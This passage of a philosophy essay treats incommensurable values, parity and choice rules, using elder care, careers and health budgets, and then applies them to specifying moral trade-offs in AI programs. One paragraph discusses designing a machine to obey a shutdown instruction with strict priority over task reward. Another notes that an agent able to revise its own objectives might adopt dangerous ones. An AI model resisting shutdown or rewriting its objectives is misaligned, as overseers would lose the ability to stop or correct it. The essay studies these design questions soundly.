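Raz took options that pass the small-improvement test to be incomparable. This is the most direct conclusion if the test's premises are true and the only positive relations are "better", "worse" and "equally good". It also doesn't require a new relation or hidden facts about the correct weighting.

Incomparability fits some pairs better than others. Hájek and Rabinowicz reserve "incomparable" for things that nobody could fittingly rank in any way. They think this is clearly true of a person and a state of affairs, but are less sure that it is ever true of two things of the same category. By this test the woman's two arrangements are comparable, because she could prefer to live with her children without making a mistake. A defender of incomparability can reply that she would be mistaken to think her preference showed which arrangement was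 better. This reply would be more convincing if careful people felt unable to weigh company against independence at all, but most people seem able to do so, though in different ways.

### Permissible preferences

Wlodek Rabinowicz builds a theory out of this kind of variation. He analyses value in terms of the attitudes that are fitting, meaning the attitudes people ought to have:

- A is better than B if people ought to prefer A.
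- A and B are equally good if people ought to be indifferent between them.
- A and B are on a par if it is permissible to prefer A and also permissible to prefer B.

Each acceptable weighting in the table gives one permissible ranking. Living alone comes first in one ranking and living with her children comes first in the other two, so for Rabinowicz the arrangements are on a par and it is false that either is better. Broome could use the same table, but for him it is indefinite which arrangement is better.

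In Rabinowicz's model, a person can prefer A, prefer B, be indifferent or have no settled attitude, and any combination of these four attitudes may be permissible as long as at least one is. That makes 2⁴ − 1 = 15 possible relations between A and B, although he accepts that some of them may never occur.

Dorr and colleagues object that the model breaks the link between "better" and "at least as good". For Rabinowicz, A is at least as good as B if people ought either to prefer A or to be indifferent. Suppose these are the only two attitudes permitted, and both are. Then A is at least as good as B, and B is not at least as good as A, but A is not better, because nobody has to prefer it. Rabinowicz seems willing to accept this result. Johan Gustafsson argues that the case for parity between values works equally well for preferences, so anyone who accepts it should also accept a fourth kind of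 preference.

The model is most plausible where informed people have opposite preferences and neither side can find a mistake in the other's reasoning. Such cases are common, but they don't prove that both preferences are permissible, since a mistake may be hard to find.

### Degrees of commensurability

Rabinowicz and Alan Hájek have extended the model to allow for degrees. They find no ranking of Einstein and Bach by genius, but find it a little easier to favour Einstein over Chopin, easier still over Schumann, and easy over Salieri. They measure how close A comes to being better than B by the proportion of permissible rankings that put A above B. If nearly all of them do, A is "almost better" than B. In the table, the visits raise the proportion of rankings that put living alone above the children's home from one in three to two in three.

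This answers one of Broome's arguments for vagueness. As an option improves, it seems to compare more and more favourably with its rival, and Broome thought vagueness explained this more easily than hard incommensurateness could. But the proportion of permissible rankings that favour the option also rises as it improves, without any vagueness.

"Almost better" behaves differently from "better". Suppose there are four options and three permissible rankings, each running from best to worst:

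- 3, 2, 1, 4
- 2, 1, 4, 3
- 1, 4, 3, 2

Options 2, 3 and 4 each rank above the option before them in two of the three rankings, but option 1 ranks above option 4 in all three. If two-thirds is enough for "almost better", a country could reform its care of the elderly three times, make it almost better each time, and end with worse care than it started with. Raising the threshold doesn't remove the problem. With *n* options arranged in the same pattern, each option after the first ranks above the one before it in (*n* − 2)/(*n* − 1) of the rankings, which is 90 per cent when there are eleven options.

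Hájek and Rabinowicz designed the model to address an argument of Parfit's about populations. Each population in a series is much larger than the one before and seems better, though its members' lives are slightly worse. The last population is vast, and its members' lives are barely worth living. If every step is an improvement, this population is better than a smaller one with excellent lives, which Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. The conclusion doesn't follow if some of the steps are only almost improvements. Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2024), in *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle*, consider the model a step forward but argue that it avoids the conclusion only with serious drawbacks. They offer another step-by-step argument for the conclusion, from weaker and more compelling assumptions.

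The proportions also depend on how we count the rankings. If we added two more acceptable weightings close to 30 per cent, living alone would come first in three rankings out of five, even though neither arrangement had changed. Hájek and Rabinowicz allow some rankings to count for more than others, and choose these weights to fit the value judgements they already accept. They don't treat the exact numbers as real. A degree of commensurability is therefore a way to organise judgements about a pair, not independent evidence for them.

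### When another society judges the same pair

If the woman moved to a village where neighbours pity anyone who lives alone, her grade for company might fall. We would then be comparing different options, so the result could change under every explanation. The case is harder if two societies judge the same woman in the same circumstances by the same covering consideration and reach opposite verdicts.

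| If the explanation is | Society 1 says living alone is better, and society 2 says living with her children is |
|---|---|
| **Ignorance** | At least one society is wrong, and perhaps nobody can tell which |
| **Vagueness** | Neither is definitely wrong, but they can't both be right in the same sense of "better" |
| **Rough equality, parity or incomparability** | Both are wrong, since neither arrangement is better |
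| **Permissible preferences** | Both are wrong about which is better, but neither is wrong to prefer what it does |

Full comparability doesn't need its own row, because its defenders have to add that the ranking is either unknown or indefinite.

None of these explanations implies the relativist's view that both societies are right, each by its own standard. Vagueness comes closest. A society might adopt a sharper sense of "better care" that gives company 30 per cent of the weight, and its members' judgements would then be true in that sense. But people elsewhere could agree that they were true in that sense, just as they can agree about who is tall for a jockey. Judgements that hold on every weighting, such as that the visits make living alone better, would be true whichever sense a society adopted.

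Relativists can still use the table by assigning one weighting to each society and saying that it alone is correct for that society's members. But they need a reason why adopting one weighting should make the others incorrect, and the failure to rank the two arrangements is not such a reason. They could also argue that societies differ over which weightings are acceptable. If only local opinion decided that 30, 55 and 70 per cent were acceptable and 5 per cent was not, then even "neither arrangement is better" would be true only relative to a society. Rabinowicz's model doesn't exclude this, because it takes the permissible rankings as given and leaves open what makes them permissible.

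## Choosing when no option is best

The old woman has to live somewhere, even if nobody can rank living alone against living with her children. Suppose she has three options: living alone, living alone with a weekly visit from a volunteer, and living with her children. The visits make living alone better on every acceptable weighting, but how either version of living alone compares with living with her children depends on which of those weightings is used.

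The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes four rules that she might follow.

| Rule | A justified choice is | What she may choose |
|---|---|---|
| **Optimising** | At least as good as every alternative | Nothing |
| **Maximising** (in Amartya Sen's sense) | Not worse than any alternative | Living alone with visits, or the children's home |
| **Satisficing** | Good enough | Any of the three, if all are good enough |
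| **Comparativism** (Ruth Chang) | Better than, equal to or on a par with every alternative | The same two as maximising if they are on a par, nothing if they are incomparable |

Optimising seems too strict. If the woman will stay in a hospital ward until she chooses, all three options may be better than the ward, yet optimising would not justify any of them. Maximising lets her leave but still rules out living alone without the visits.

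Satisficing would let the daughter turn down the visits even if accepting them required no sacrifice from her. Optimisers accept that people should sometimes settle for good enough, because looking for something better isn't always worth it. Satisficers go further and say that settling can be justified in itself, and some think it expresses a virtue. That is easier to believe when someone declines a second slice of cake than when a daughter declines visits on her mother's behalf.

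The dispute between maximising and comparativism is about incomparable options. Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, argues that one option can be "not worse" than another either because the two are equally good or because they are incomparable. In the first case, a person has reached a conclusion about how the options compare and can simply pick one. In the second, there is no such conclusion to reach, and although the person can still plump for one, Chang does not count this as an exercise of rationality. She thinks people do choose careers and places to live as rational agents, so these options must usually be comparable.

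Chang also criticises Joseph Raz's view that people can choose rationally between incomparable options. In his example, someone who can't compare a pear and a banana may rationally choose the pear because they want it. Chang replies that if wanting the pear matters to the choice, it should have counted in the comparison from the start, and the pear may then have been better. If it doesn't matter, appealing to it changes the question.

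A defender of maximising need not rely on wants. The old woman has good reasons to live with her children and good reasons to live alone with visits, and it is hard to see why acting on either set would be irrational just because it doesn't defeat the other. Hsieh (2007), in *Is incomparability a problem for anyone?*, likewise defends justified choice between incomparable options, on grounds that he thinks comparativists can accept. He wants to help them avoid a problem with relying on a fourth relation such as parity, since "at least as good as" may then stop being transitive. If options on a par count as at least as good as each other, living alone is at least as good as living with her children, which is at least as good as living alone with visits, even though living alone is worse than living alone with visits.

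### Losing money by permitted steps

Any rule that lets people choose freely between unranked options has a problem when the choices repeat. Suppose neither a musical career nor a legal one is better, and a few thousand dollars either way makes no difference to this. A clarinettist earns $50,000 a year and has $20,000 in savings. She receives three offers in quick succession:

1. A law firm offers her a job. It is not worse than her present one, so she may take it.
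2. Her orchestra offers to take her back at $48,000. This is not worse than the legal job, so she may accept.
3. The orchestra offers to restore her old salary for a single payment of $1,000. This is better than staying on $48,000, so she pays.

She now has her original job and only $19,000. Ten rounds would cost her $10,000. She could also end up worse off without paying any fee. If the orchestra took $2,000 off its offer each time she came back, and the law firm cut its offers enough to keep the careers unranked, five round trips would leave her earning $40,000.

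Maximising permits every step, and so does comparativism if the careers are on a par. Satisficing stops the decline once her job is no longer good enough, but until then it lets her accept each pay cut directly, without switching to law in between. Optimising forbids the first move, but it doesn't justify staying in the orchestra either.

One reply, which the encyclopedia takes partly from Hsieh, is that constant switching defeats the point of having a career. Careers go well only if people stay with them, so someone who keeps switching has in effect chosen neither. A successful career may also require a person to come to care about what is good in it. Once the clarinettist does, the attractions of law may no longer apply to her in the same way. This is convincing about careers, but the value of a week's skiing doesn't depend on years of commitment. The reply therefore doesn't help someone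 who swaps a skiing voucher for a beach holiday voucher, and then swaps that for a voucher for a slightly worse skiing holiday.

John Broome accepts that a decision can sometimes create value but doubts that it always does. He suggests instead that when the clarinettist chose law over her old job, she also chose it over any worse job in music. When the $48,000 offer arrives, she has already decided against it and should stay in law. She may still change her mind, provided she repudiates her earlier decision. Changing her mind may leave her worse off than she could have been, but Broome does not think this makes her irrational. He finds her condition puzzling only if "at one single time you are willing to endorse both decisions".

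The idea of acceptable weightings helps explain what is wrong with endorsing both. A weighting that puts the law firm above the orchestra at $50,000 must also put it above the orchestra at $48,000, so no single weighting supports both of her first two moves. Broome's reply doesn't protect her savings, though, because she could sincerely repudiate her last decision every time and keep paying.

Chang's reply depends on distinguishing two sources of reasons. Given reasons come from facts outside a person's will, such as how well a job pays and how interesting it is. When these leave two options on a par, Chang thinks a person can create a will-based reason by committing to some feature of one of them. If the clarinettist commits to the excitement of performing, she may then have most reason to stay in music. Given reasons limit this power, so nobody can create a reason to commit murder.

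Chang compares making a commitment with stipulating what a word means, an activity that makes sense only if it can succeed. But people can wrongly assume they are able to do something, so the comparison doesn't establish that willing creates reasons.

Even if it does, commitment prevents the losses only for as long as it lasts. Chang distinguishes it from what decision theorists call resolute choice, in which a person adopts a plan that binds them later. She thinks someone can commit to building a life with George and undo the commitment a moment later. She also thinks a person can rationally make no commitment and drift into law because it is the easiest path or pleases their parents. Her theory can therefore explain why someone who stays put has good reason to, but it doesn't show that someone who keeps switching is irrational.

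### Hare's coin toss

Uncertainty creates another difficulty, which the philosopher Caspar Hare introduced in his paper "Take the Sugar". Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, give a version about careers. Someone has no preference between being a lawyer and being a poet, and an extra dollar of salary would not change that. They must choose between two gambles on a fair coin.

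| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Plain** | Lawyer | Poet |
| **Sweetened** | Poet + $1 | Lawyer + $1 |

According to a principle called Stochastic Dominance, people must prefer one gamble to another if it gives them the same chances of getting things they like more. Both gambles offer a 50 per cent chance of each career, and the sweetened one adds a dollar whatever happens, so the person must prefer it. Hare reaches the same conclusion.

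Under Statewise Maximality, by contrast, people need not prefer a gamble if, however things turn out, they would not prefer its outcome. If the coin lands heads, the choice is between being a poet with an extra dollar and being a lawyer, and the person prefers neither. The same is true if it lands tails, so they are free to take the plain gamble.

One argument for this freedom is that the person knows they would have no preference if they saw how the coin landed, so they need not have one now. Francis and Gustafsson reply that people should not always adopt the attitudes they know they would have with full information. Suppose one ticket pays a dollar on heads and another pays a dollar on tails. Anyone who saw how the coin landed would prefer one of the tickets, but before seeing it they should be indifferent.

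They also argue directly for taking the sweetened gamble:

1. If one outcome is at least as good as another in every respect a person cares about, it doesn't matter to that person which of the two comes with heads and which with tails.
2. Some outcome, such as a long illness, is worse than both careers in every respect. So swapping heads and tails makes no difference to a gamble between law and illness, or to one between illness and poetry.
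3. It then makes no difference to a gamble between law and poetry either. This follows from transitivity and the Sure-Thing Principle, which tells people to ignore any state in which two gambles have the same outcome.
4. So the plain gamble is exactly as good as one that gives poetry on heads and law on tails.
5. The sweetened gamble is that second gamble with a dollar added on both sides. It is therefore better than the plain one.

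The argument is strong because its first step concerns only outcomes that people can easily compare, so a critic would do better to reject the Sure-Thing Principle, which some decision theorists already doubt for other reasons. The encyclopedia reports little consensus. Doody's *Hard Choices Made Harder* proves that any decision theory for such preferences must violate at least one of a handful of individually plausible constraints.

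Francis and Gustafsson's example of two job offers shows why the issue matters for maximising. One offer is $160,000 a year with 35 days' holiday. The other is an equal chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days, which averages $150,000 and 30 days. Someone who values every dollar equally and every day off equally would presumably prefer the certain offer, even if they would not prefer it to either of the other packages on its own. So a person who applies "choose what nothing beats" to each possible outcome separately may accept a gamble that is worse overall.

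### Need against benefit in health care

The rules are harder to apply when a public body chooses for other people. In *Problems of Incommensurability*, Boot describes a budget that covers treatment for 500 of 1,000 patients with the same disease. Half the patients have a serious form, and treatment would give each of them one quality-adjusted life year (QALY), a measure that combines length and quality of life. The other half are less ill and would gain two QALYs each. Treating the sicker half would produce 500 QALYs, and treating the other half 1,000.

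Boot thinks that neither policy is better, and that this would probably still be true if treating the less ill produced 2,000 QALYs. He calls this the large improvement phenomenon, because even doubling the benefit of one policy does not make it better than the other.

Suppose one QALY for the sickest counts for as much as *w* QALYs for less ill patients. Treating the sickest is better if 500*w* is more than 1,000, so *w* must be above 2. After the benefit to the others doubles, *w* must be above 4. In a study by Erik Nord that inspired the example, well-informed people and medical professionals gave helping the worst-off weights that differed by a factor of 70.

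Boot thinks this spread supports the view that no single weight is correct, though he accepts that disagreement doesn't prove it. The spread also doesn't show that all of the weights are acceptable. If every weight from 1 to 70 were acceptable, treating the less ill would be better on all of them only if it produced more than 35,000 QALYs, or 70 for each patient, so maximising would rule out almost nothing. A health authority that wants to use the rule needs reasons to exclude some of the weights people hold.

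The authority could split the budget evenly, which would treat 250 patients from each group and produce 750 QALYs. Maximising permits this, because neither of the other policies is better than the split on every acceptable weight. But the split is not better than both of the others on any weight. Treating only the sickest is best if *w* is above 2, treating only the less ill is best if *w* is below 2, and all three policies are equally good if *w* is 2. Someone who favours the split therefore needs a further reason, such as the fairness of giving both groups some of the treatment.

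Boot's main concern is how to justify the decision. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart saw the same difficulty in choosing between public policies that serve very different goods. A person choosing a career can simply say that both options were permissible, but that doesn't answer an untreated patient who reasonably asks why the authority chose the policy that left her out. Boot concludes that without determinate weights, no impartial and complete justification is possible.

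Andersson and Herlitz see a gap as an opportunity because it leaves room for other criteria, such as which option fits best with one's earlier choices. Consistency can also prevent waste. Suppose a hospital has two budgets, each of which could treat 100 of the sickest patients and give them one QALY each. The first budget would produce 150 QALYs if spent on less ill patients, and the second would produce 300. If all weights from 1 to 4 on the sickest patients' QALYs are acceptable, the hospital may spend each budget either way. It might spend the first on the less ill and the second on the sickest. The reverse would help just as many of the sickest and produce twice as many QALYs for the less ill.

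The hospital's mistake is like the clarinettist's. Its first decision requires a weight of at most 1.5, and its second requires a weight of at least 3. Using one weight for both budgets would have avoided the waste. Part of the answer to an untreated patient is that the authority needed to use a single weight and applied the same one to everybody.

### When communities settle on different weights

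Suppose two regions face Boot's choice. The northern region settles on a weight of 1.5 and treats the less ill, while the southern one settles on 3 and treats the sickest. If both weights are acceptable and neither is uniquely correct, neither region has made a mistake.

Chang similarly says that two people in similar circumstances may commit to different careers, and each may then have most reason to pursue their own. But she describes commitment as something a person does alone, and residents who voted against their region's policy have not committed to it. A better basis for the policy is Scanlon's principle about respecting reasonable settled practices, together with the need to treat patients consistently. It would then be wrong for a southern doctor to give less ill patients priority, but right for a northern doctor to do so.

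That difference is context-dependence rather than relativism, because the same rule applies to both doctors. Each should follow the weight that their health service has settled on, provided it is within the acceptable range. On the view described here, neither policy is better than the other in any region, whereas a relativist would say that each is better relative to its own region. A region that gave no weight to patients from a religious minority would be wrong, however many residents approved.

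This conclusion depends on why the policies have no apparent ranking. If there is a single correct weight that nobody knows, at least one region is mistaken, as with the old woman's arrangements. The view also needs a reason other than local approval for counting 1.5 and 3 as acceptable. Otherwise, local approval could determine the acceptable range, which would bring back relativism.

The same reasoning applies to care for old people. One society may pay for pensions and weekly visits while another helps families take their parents in, and neither has to be wrong. But if the first society cancelled the visits and gained nothing in return, it would be choosing to provide worse care than it could, and people in both societies could say so.

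## Choosing a form for moral norms in a machine

A public body can debate how to weigh two values each time they conflict. If a program makes the decision instead, someone has to specify beforehand how it will combine them. Suppose a care service uses software to choose how to watch over an old woman who lives alone, and the service has scored four options from 0 to 10 for privacy and for safety.

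| Option | Privacy | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| **A:** motion sensors | 8 | 3 |
| **A+:** the same sensors, with faster deletion of the data | 8.2 | 3 |
| **B:** cameras in the main rooms | 4 | 6 |
| **D:** a monthly automated phone call | 8.5 | 0 |

Even if all these scores are right, the programmers need a method for turning two numbers into a choice. Each method depends on an assumption about whether the options can be ranked.

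### The same scores in five forms

The simplest form is a single weighted score. If privacy has a weight of *w*, an option scores

*w × privacy + (1 − w) × safety*.

With *w* at 0.5, A scores 5.5 and B scores 5.0, so the program ranks A above B. The formula adds points of one value to points of the other, so it needs cardinal scales and an exchange rate. At 0.5, one point of privacy makes up for one point of safety. The formula ranks or ties every pair of options, and even the slightest improvement to one option breaks a tie. If B scored 7 for safety, it would tie with A and lose to A+.

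Self-driving cars commonly use this form. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2026) describes how the planning software compares possible paths at every moment and takes the one that scores best on a weighted combination of safety, comfort, progress, lane position and energy use. Engineers choose the weights by running test scenarios. Nobody claims that the weights are a defensible moral judgement about how to distribute risk, although they affect who bears it.

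A strict priority order needs no exchange rate between values. The program compares options on the most important value and uses the next one only to break ties. If privacy comes first, it selects D, because 8.5 is more than 8.2, even though D does nothing for the woman's safety. If safety comes first, it selects B. This form needs only an ordering for each value and ranks every pair of options, but it requires one value to always outweigh the other, which is hard to believe about privacy and safety.

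Giving one norm strict priority over other goals is more plausible when the norm is to obey an instruction to shut down. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) consider a machine that should obey such an instruction however much it could achieve by carrying on. A weighted score could include a bonus for obeying. But if each task is worth up to 10 points, a bonus of 11 is enough when one task remains and too small when two do. An infinite bonus would always be enough, but the total would then be infinite whether the machine had done a task well or badly. Benavoli et al. therefore score obedience separately from the task and give it strict priority.

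Programmers can also have the program list the undominated options instead of trading the values off. An option is undominated if no other option is at least as good on every value and better on at least one. A drops out because A+ is equally safe and more private, while A+, B and D stay on the list. This form also needs only an ordering for each value, and it requires no assumption about how much one value matters compared with another.

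Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues used such a list to study how far a donated liver should travel. Sharing livers across a whole country helps the sickest patients wherever they live, but longer journeys cost more and put the organ at risk. According to Wang, the researchers used historical US data to simulate hundreds of policies, which they compared on total deaths, regional differences in access, transport distance and the severity of the patients who received transplants. They discarded the dominated policies and left policymakers to make the trade-off among the rest. Each policy is a scoring rule, such as medical urgency minus a penalty for distance, so the program can rank every patient once people have chosen a policy.

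The care service might instead think that any weight on privacy from 0.4 to 0.6 is acceptable and that none is uniquely correct. It can then store the whole range and have the program rank one option above another only if the first option scores higher under every weight in that range.

| Weight on privacy | A | A+ | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.4** | 5.0 | 5.08 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| **0.5** | 5.5 | 5.6 | 5.0 | 4.25 |
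| **0.6** | 6.0 | 6.12 | 4.8 | 5.1 |

B scores higher than A at a weight of 0.4 but lower at 0.5 and 0.6, so A and B are unranked. A+ scores higher than A at every weight but still lower than B at 0.4, so A+ and B are also unranked. D is undominated, but it scores lower than A at every weight in the range and would score higher only if privacy had more than six-sevenths of the weight. The set of weightings therefore excludes D, which the list of undominated options could not do, but leaves A and B unranked.

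The programmers also need a rule for selecting from what remains. Suppose A+ isn't available and the service adds option C, a single camera in the hall, which scores 6 for privacy and 4.4 for safety. C is not the best of the three at any weight, but it beats A at 0.4 and B at 0.6, so neither of them beats it at every weight. Benavoli and colleagues formalise two rules for such cases. One keeps any option that no single rival beats at every weight, which would allow C, while the other keeps only options that are best at some weight, which would reject it. The health authority that considered splitting its budget faced the same question.

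The last form lets weights or rules change with the context. In a hospital, the service might give privacy a weight from 0.2 to 0.3. If the options' scores on each value stay the same, A gets between 4.0 and 4.5 and B between 5.4 and 5.6, so B is better across the whole range.

The change in weights is context-dependence if a common standard explains it, such as the principle that safety deserves more weight where people are more likely to collapse. The same rule *f* then covers both places, and the woman at home can agree that cameras are better on the ward. Under relativism, no common standard fixes the weights. Two societies might use different weights in identical hospitals, and each set would be correct for its own society without any further moral principle to explain why. The same program, with a table of weights for each place, could implement either view, so someone would have to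 ask why the weights differ to find out which view it implements.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) uses Berlin's view of values to argue that any attempt to put values on a single scale must weight them arbitrarily, leave some out, or violate transitivity by switching between orderings as the context changes. But switching with context need not violate transitivity. A person's ranking of values at home and their ranking on a hospital ward can each be consistent, and a contradiction arises only if someone combines the two as though they applied to the same setting.

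Rules can vary with context too. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that the company nuTonomy used for self-driving cars. Each rule measures how badly a path would violate it, and a "rulebook" gives some rules priority over others but need not order every pair. One path is at least as good as another if, for every rule it violates more, it violates some higher-priority rule less. For example, a car can stay in its lane and pass close to an obstacle, or cross the line and leave more room. If neither the rule about staying in lane nor the rule about leaving room has priority over the other, the rulebook doesn't rank the two paths.

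Censi and colleagues suggest an international rulebook that each region refines. Regions can fill gaps in the common standard but can't reverse any ranking already in it. The two health regions that settled on different acceptable weights did much the same. A relativist who thought a region could correctly reverse the international priorities would need a separate rulebook for it. The method also shows that a gap in a program need not represent a gap in value. Its designers leave some paths unranked because they don't care which one the car takes, and developers fill in the missing priorities before the car drives.

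### Choices that optimisers miss

Wang calls a choice hard when the options are incommensurable, and argues that current AI agents can't identify such choices because their designers build them to optimise. An agent that uses a single weighted score can't identify them because the score ranks or ties every pair of options. Listing the undominated options doesn't solve the problem. Preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake could both be on the list, since only the second provides cake, but nobody would find that choice hard. The list also fails to distinguish incommensurable options from equally good ones. If a shopper can have either three apples and four oranges or one apple and seven oranges, neither option dominates the other, whether the shopper is indifferent between them or has no ranking.

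Researchers can measure how evenly an agent spreads its probabilities over the possible actions. An even spread may reflect a hard choice, but it could also come from a tie or from missing information.

Wang's best reason for thinking this matters is that a program may misrepresent people who are in no doubt. Suppose all experts on care accept exactly the weights from 0.4 to 0.6. They are certain that A and B are unranked, but a program with a weight of 0.5 reports that A is better. Wang also thinks people would distrust an agent that never found a choice hard. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student torn between fighting the Nazis and staying with his mother, and we might well distrust the student if he had felt no difficulty. This second reason is weaker because, as Wang accepts, people have long relied on software that does not represent hard choices. Wang also accepts that speed sometimes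 matters more, since a self-driving car that referred every hard choice to its passenger would be dangerous.

Training an agent on people's choices doesn't solve the problem, because the record of a choice doesn't show how the person made it. Someone who picks Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday may already have preferred Lisbon, may have picked it arbitrarily, or may have found the choice hard and come to prefer Lisbon by thinking about it.

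Forcing people to choose makes matters worse. Benavoli and colleagues model a woman who cares about two things and weights them slightly differently each time she has to decide, so she sometimes reverses an earlier choice when the two conflict. A machine that assumes she has a single utility function will treat these reversals as errors, although her underlying preferences are rational. If the machine also ignores its uncertainty about what she wants, it will never defer to her.

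They propose letting people select both options, which partly answers Wang. In one simulation, they generated 100 such choices from two hidden utility functions, and their method recovered functions that would produce the same choices. But the method assumed that there were two functions. Real people might also select both options because the difference is too small for them to tell which is better.

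A longer small-improvement test could help to rule out the possibility that people select both options only because they can't notice small differences in value. Suppose a man notices any difference above a certain size. After one noticeable improvement to A, both versions could still be too close to B for him to tell them apart from it. After a second, the first and last versions would differ by more than twice that size, so he would notice a difference between B and at least one of them. If he still selected both options every time he compared a version of A with B, a fixed limit on what he can notice would not explain it. Wang doubts that surveys could collect such information on a large scale, because few people can reliably distinguish incommensurability from indifference or doubt. But this test only requires people to compare options, not to know what incommensurability is.

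Wang proposes an ensemble, a group of reward models (programs that score outcomes) with slightly different weights. The agent prefers an option only if every model scores it higher, and classifies the choice as hard if the models disagree. This turns the permissible-preference model into a design, though Wang has not tested it. With three models that weight privacy at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, the care program would classify both the choice between A and B and the choice between A+ and B as hard. It would reject D because all three models score A higher.

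An ensemble would be slower and more expensive than a single model. The ends of its range of weights would also be as precise as a single weight. If A+ scored just over 8.5 for privacy, it would beat B at every weight from 0.4 to 0.6, and it is hard to see why the boundary should fall exactly there. Two options with different scores could never count as equally good, because they can tie at no more than one weight.

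An agent that has identified a hard choice still has to act. In Wang's view, people can reconsider their aims until they form a preference, but no known AI system can change its objectives similarly. The agent could consult a person or pick at random. Picking at random might be harmless once, but a program that did it repeatedly could waste money like the hospital with two budgets. Wang leaves open whether anyone should build agents that can resolve hard choices for themselves, because an agent that can revise its objectives might adopt dangerous ones.

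Goodman (2021) had already reached a stronger conclusion in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*. Machine learning needs an objective function, which reduces everything good and bad about a result to one number. Goodman argues that if Chang is right about parity, a single number can't represent some of our choices, and AI can't and shouldn't resolve them.

Goodman's main example is fairness in hiring. Suppose 60 of 100 male applicants and 40 of 100 female applicants are suitable. A program that made no mistakes would recommend 60 men and 40 women. Suitable men and suitable women would have the same chance of a recommendation, which satisfies one common definition of fairness. But among applicants overall, men would have a better chance than women, which violates another. Goodman cites a survey of more than 21 definitions and concludes that some of them are on a par,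 so only people can commit to one.

The conflict doesn't show that the definitions are on a par, since one may still be better than another for a particular use. And if two definitions are on a par, programmers could represent this with a set of weightings. So Goodman has shown a limit only of programs that use a single score. The argument is more convincing about responsibility, because an employer shouldn't be able to avoid answering for a definition of fairness by leaving the choice to software.

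Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2019), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, also start from Chang's work but focus on who takes part in the decision. The American Civil Liberties Union used Amazon's face-recognition system to compare members of Congress with arrest photographs. It reported that the system wrongly matched some members, 40 per cent of whom were people of colour. Amazon replied that the testers had set the confidence threshold lower than it recommended for such a use. A lower threshold generally produces more false matches and fewer missed ones, so whoever sets it is weighing one harm against another. Dobbe and colleagues want the people a system affects to be able to object while developers are designing, training and deploying it.

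### Parity and preset commitments

Laitinen and Sahlgren, in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices*, think that robots could in principle compare most of the pairs that philosophers find puzzling, because there is usually a covering consideration. But robots would have difficulty even without such pairs, because their data describe the world, and value is not proportional to the quantities measured. A tenth car is much less useful to its owner than the first, and a machine with one part missing may be worthless. Likewise, twice as many sensors need not make an old woman twice as safe. Someone therefore has to judge what the quantities are worth before there are any scores to combine.

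They expect parity to make things much harder because it isn't transitive. A may be on a par with B, and B with A+, although A+ is better than A. They argue that a program could not work this out from information about each option separately and would need data about pairs. For 1,000 options, there are 499,500 pairs. This seems too pessimistic, because the care program produces the same pattern from two scores for each option and a range of weights. It would need data about pairs only if parity depended on something that the separate scores left out.

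Their objection to programming a commitment is stronger. Chang thinks a person can settle a choice between options on a par by committing to one of them. Laitinen and Sahlgren reply that robots have no will with which to commit, and that a commitment by the designer only moves the problem to other comparisons. If the designer tells the program to choose A over B, the program may still have no answer for a slightly better version of B. Narrowing the range of weights has the same result. A beats B at every weight from 0.45 to 0.6, but a version of B that scored 6.5 for safety would again be unranked against A.

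Laitinen and Sahlgren also question whether designers have the authority to make such commitments for other people. The old woman could choose her own settings, but those settings might not cover a conflict that arose later. They end by suggesting that it may be enough to treat all the options in a hard choice as acceptable and flip a coin. This is reasonable for A and B if the woman has agreed to both, and it at least avoids ranking them more precisely than the values allow.

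### What each view of value requires

Philosophers who disagree about why two options seem unranked can often use the same program, but they would interpret its output differently.

| View | A suitable form | What "unranked" would mean |
|---|---|---|
| **One known weighting is correct** | A weighted score | It never occurs |
| **One value trumps another** | A strict priority order | It never occurs |
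| **One unknown weighting is correct** | A range of weights, with a probability for each | Nobody knows which option is better |
| **"Better" is vague** | A set of weightings, one for each precise meaning | It is indefinite which option is better |
| **Several preferences are permissible** | A set of weightings, one for each permissible ranking | People may prefer either option |
| **Some options are on a par** | A set of weightings, or a label for each pair | Neither is better, but they are comparable |
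| **Some options are incomparable** | A set of weightings, or the undominated list if no trade-offs are possible | No positive relation holds |
| **Relativism** | Any of these, with a separate version for each society | It depends on the society's code |

These interpretations can lead to different choices. If only one weight between 0.4 and 0.6 is correct, and each is equally likely to be the correct one, the average is 0.5, which gives the service some reason to choose A over B. If every weight in the range is permissible, there is no correct weight to estimate, and choosing B is just as reasonable.

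Chang might object that a set of weightings only imitates parity, since she thinks parity is a distinct relation in addition to better, worse and equal. A separate label for pairs on a par would fit her view, but the program would still need a way to decide which pairs get it.

Agent relativism is easy to represent, because the programmers can store a moral code for each society and have the program look up the right one. Under appraiser relativism, the program also needs input about who is judging. The old woman, her son and the company that made the cameras might judge the same choice by different standards, and no single stored answer would be correct for all of them.

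### Can anyone write morality down?

All the forms used for the care example require someone to list the relevant values in advance. In *Virtue and Reason*, McDowell (1979) denies that a mature moral outlook can be reduced to a set of rules. He argues that however carefully people wrote the rules, cases would arise in which applying them mechanically seemed wrong. He also rejects general rankings of concerns, including separate rankings for different types of situation, so changing the weights between home and hospital would not meet his objection. Nussbaum takes a similar view from Aristotle, treating rules as summaries of wise decisions about particular cases.

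Suppose the old woman's son wants the cameras so that he can control who visits her and what she does with her money. A perceptive carer might see this as the most important fact about the choice, but the scores for privacy and safety don't reflect it. The programmers could add a score for control by relatives, but McDowell would expect another case to reveal something else they had missed.

He also thinks that weighing reasons sometimes misdescribes good judgement. When courage requires someone to stay in a dangerous place, the danger is "silenced". A brave person sees it as no reason to leave in that situation, rather than as a reason that others outweigh. A weighted score would always give danger some weight. A program can imitate silencing by setting a weight to zero in some contexts, such as the weight on privacy during a fire, but only if someone has anticipated the context or the program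 has learned to recognise it.

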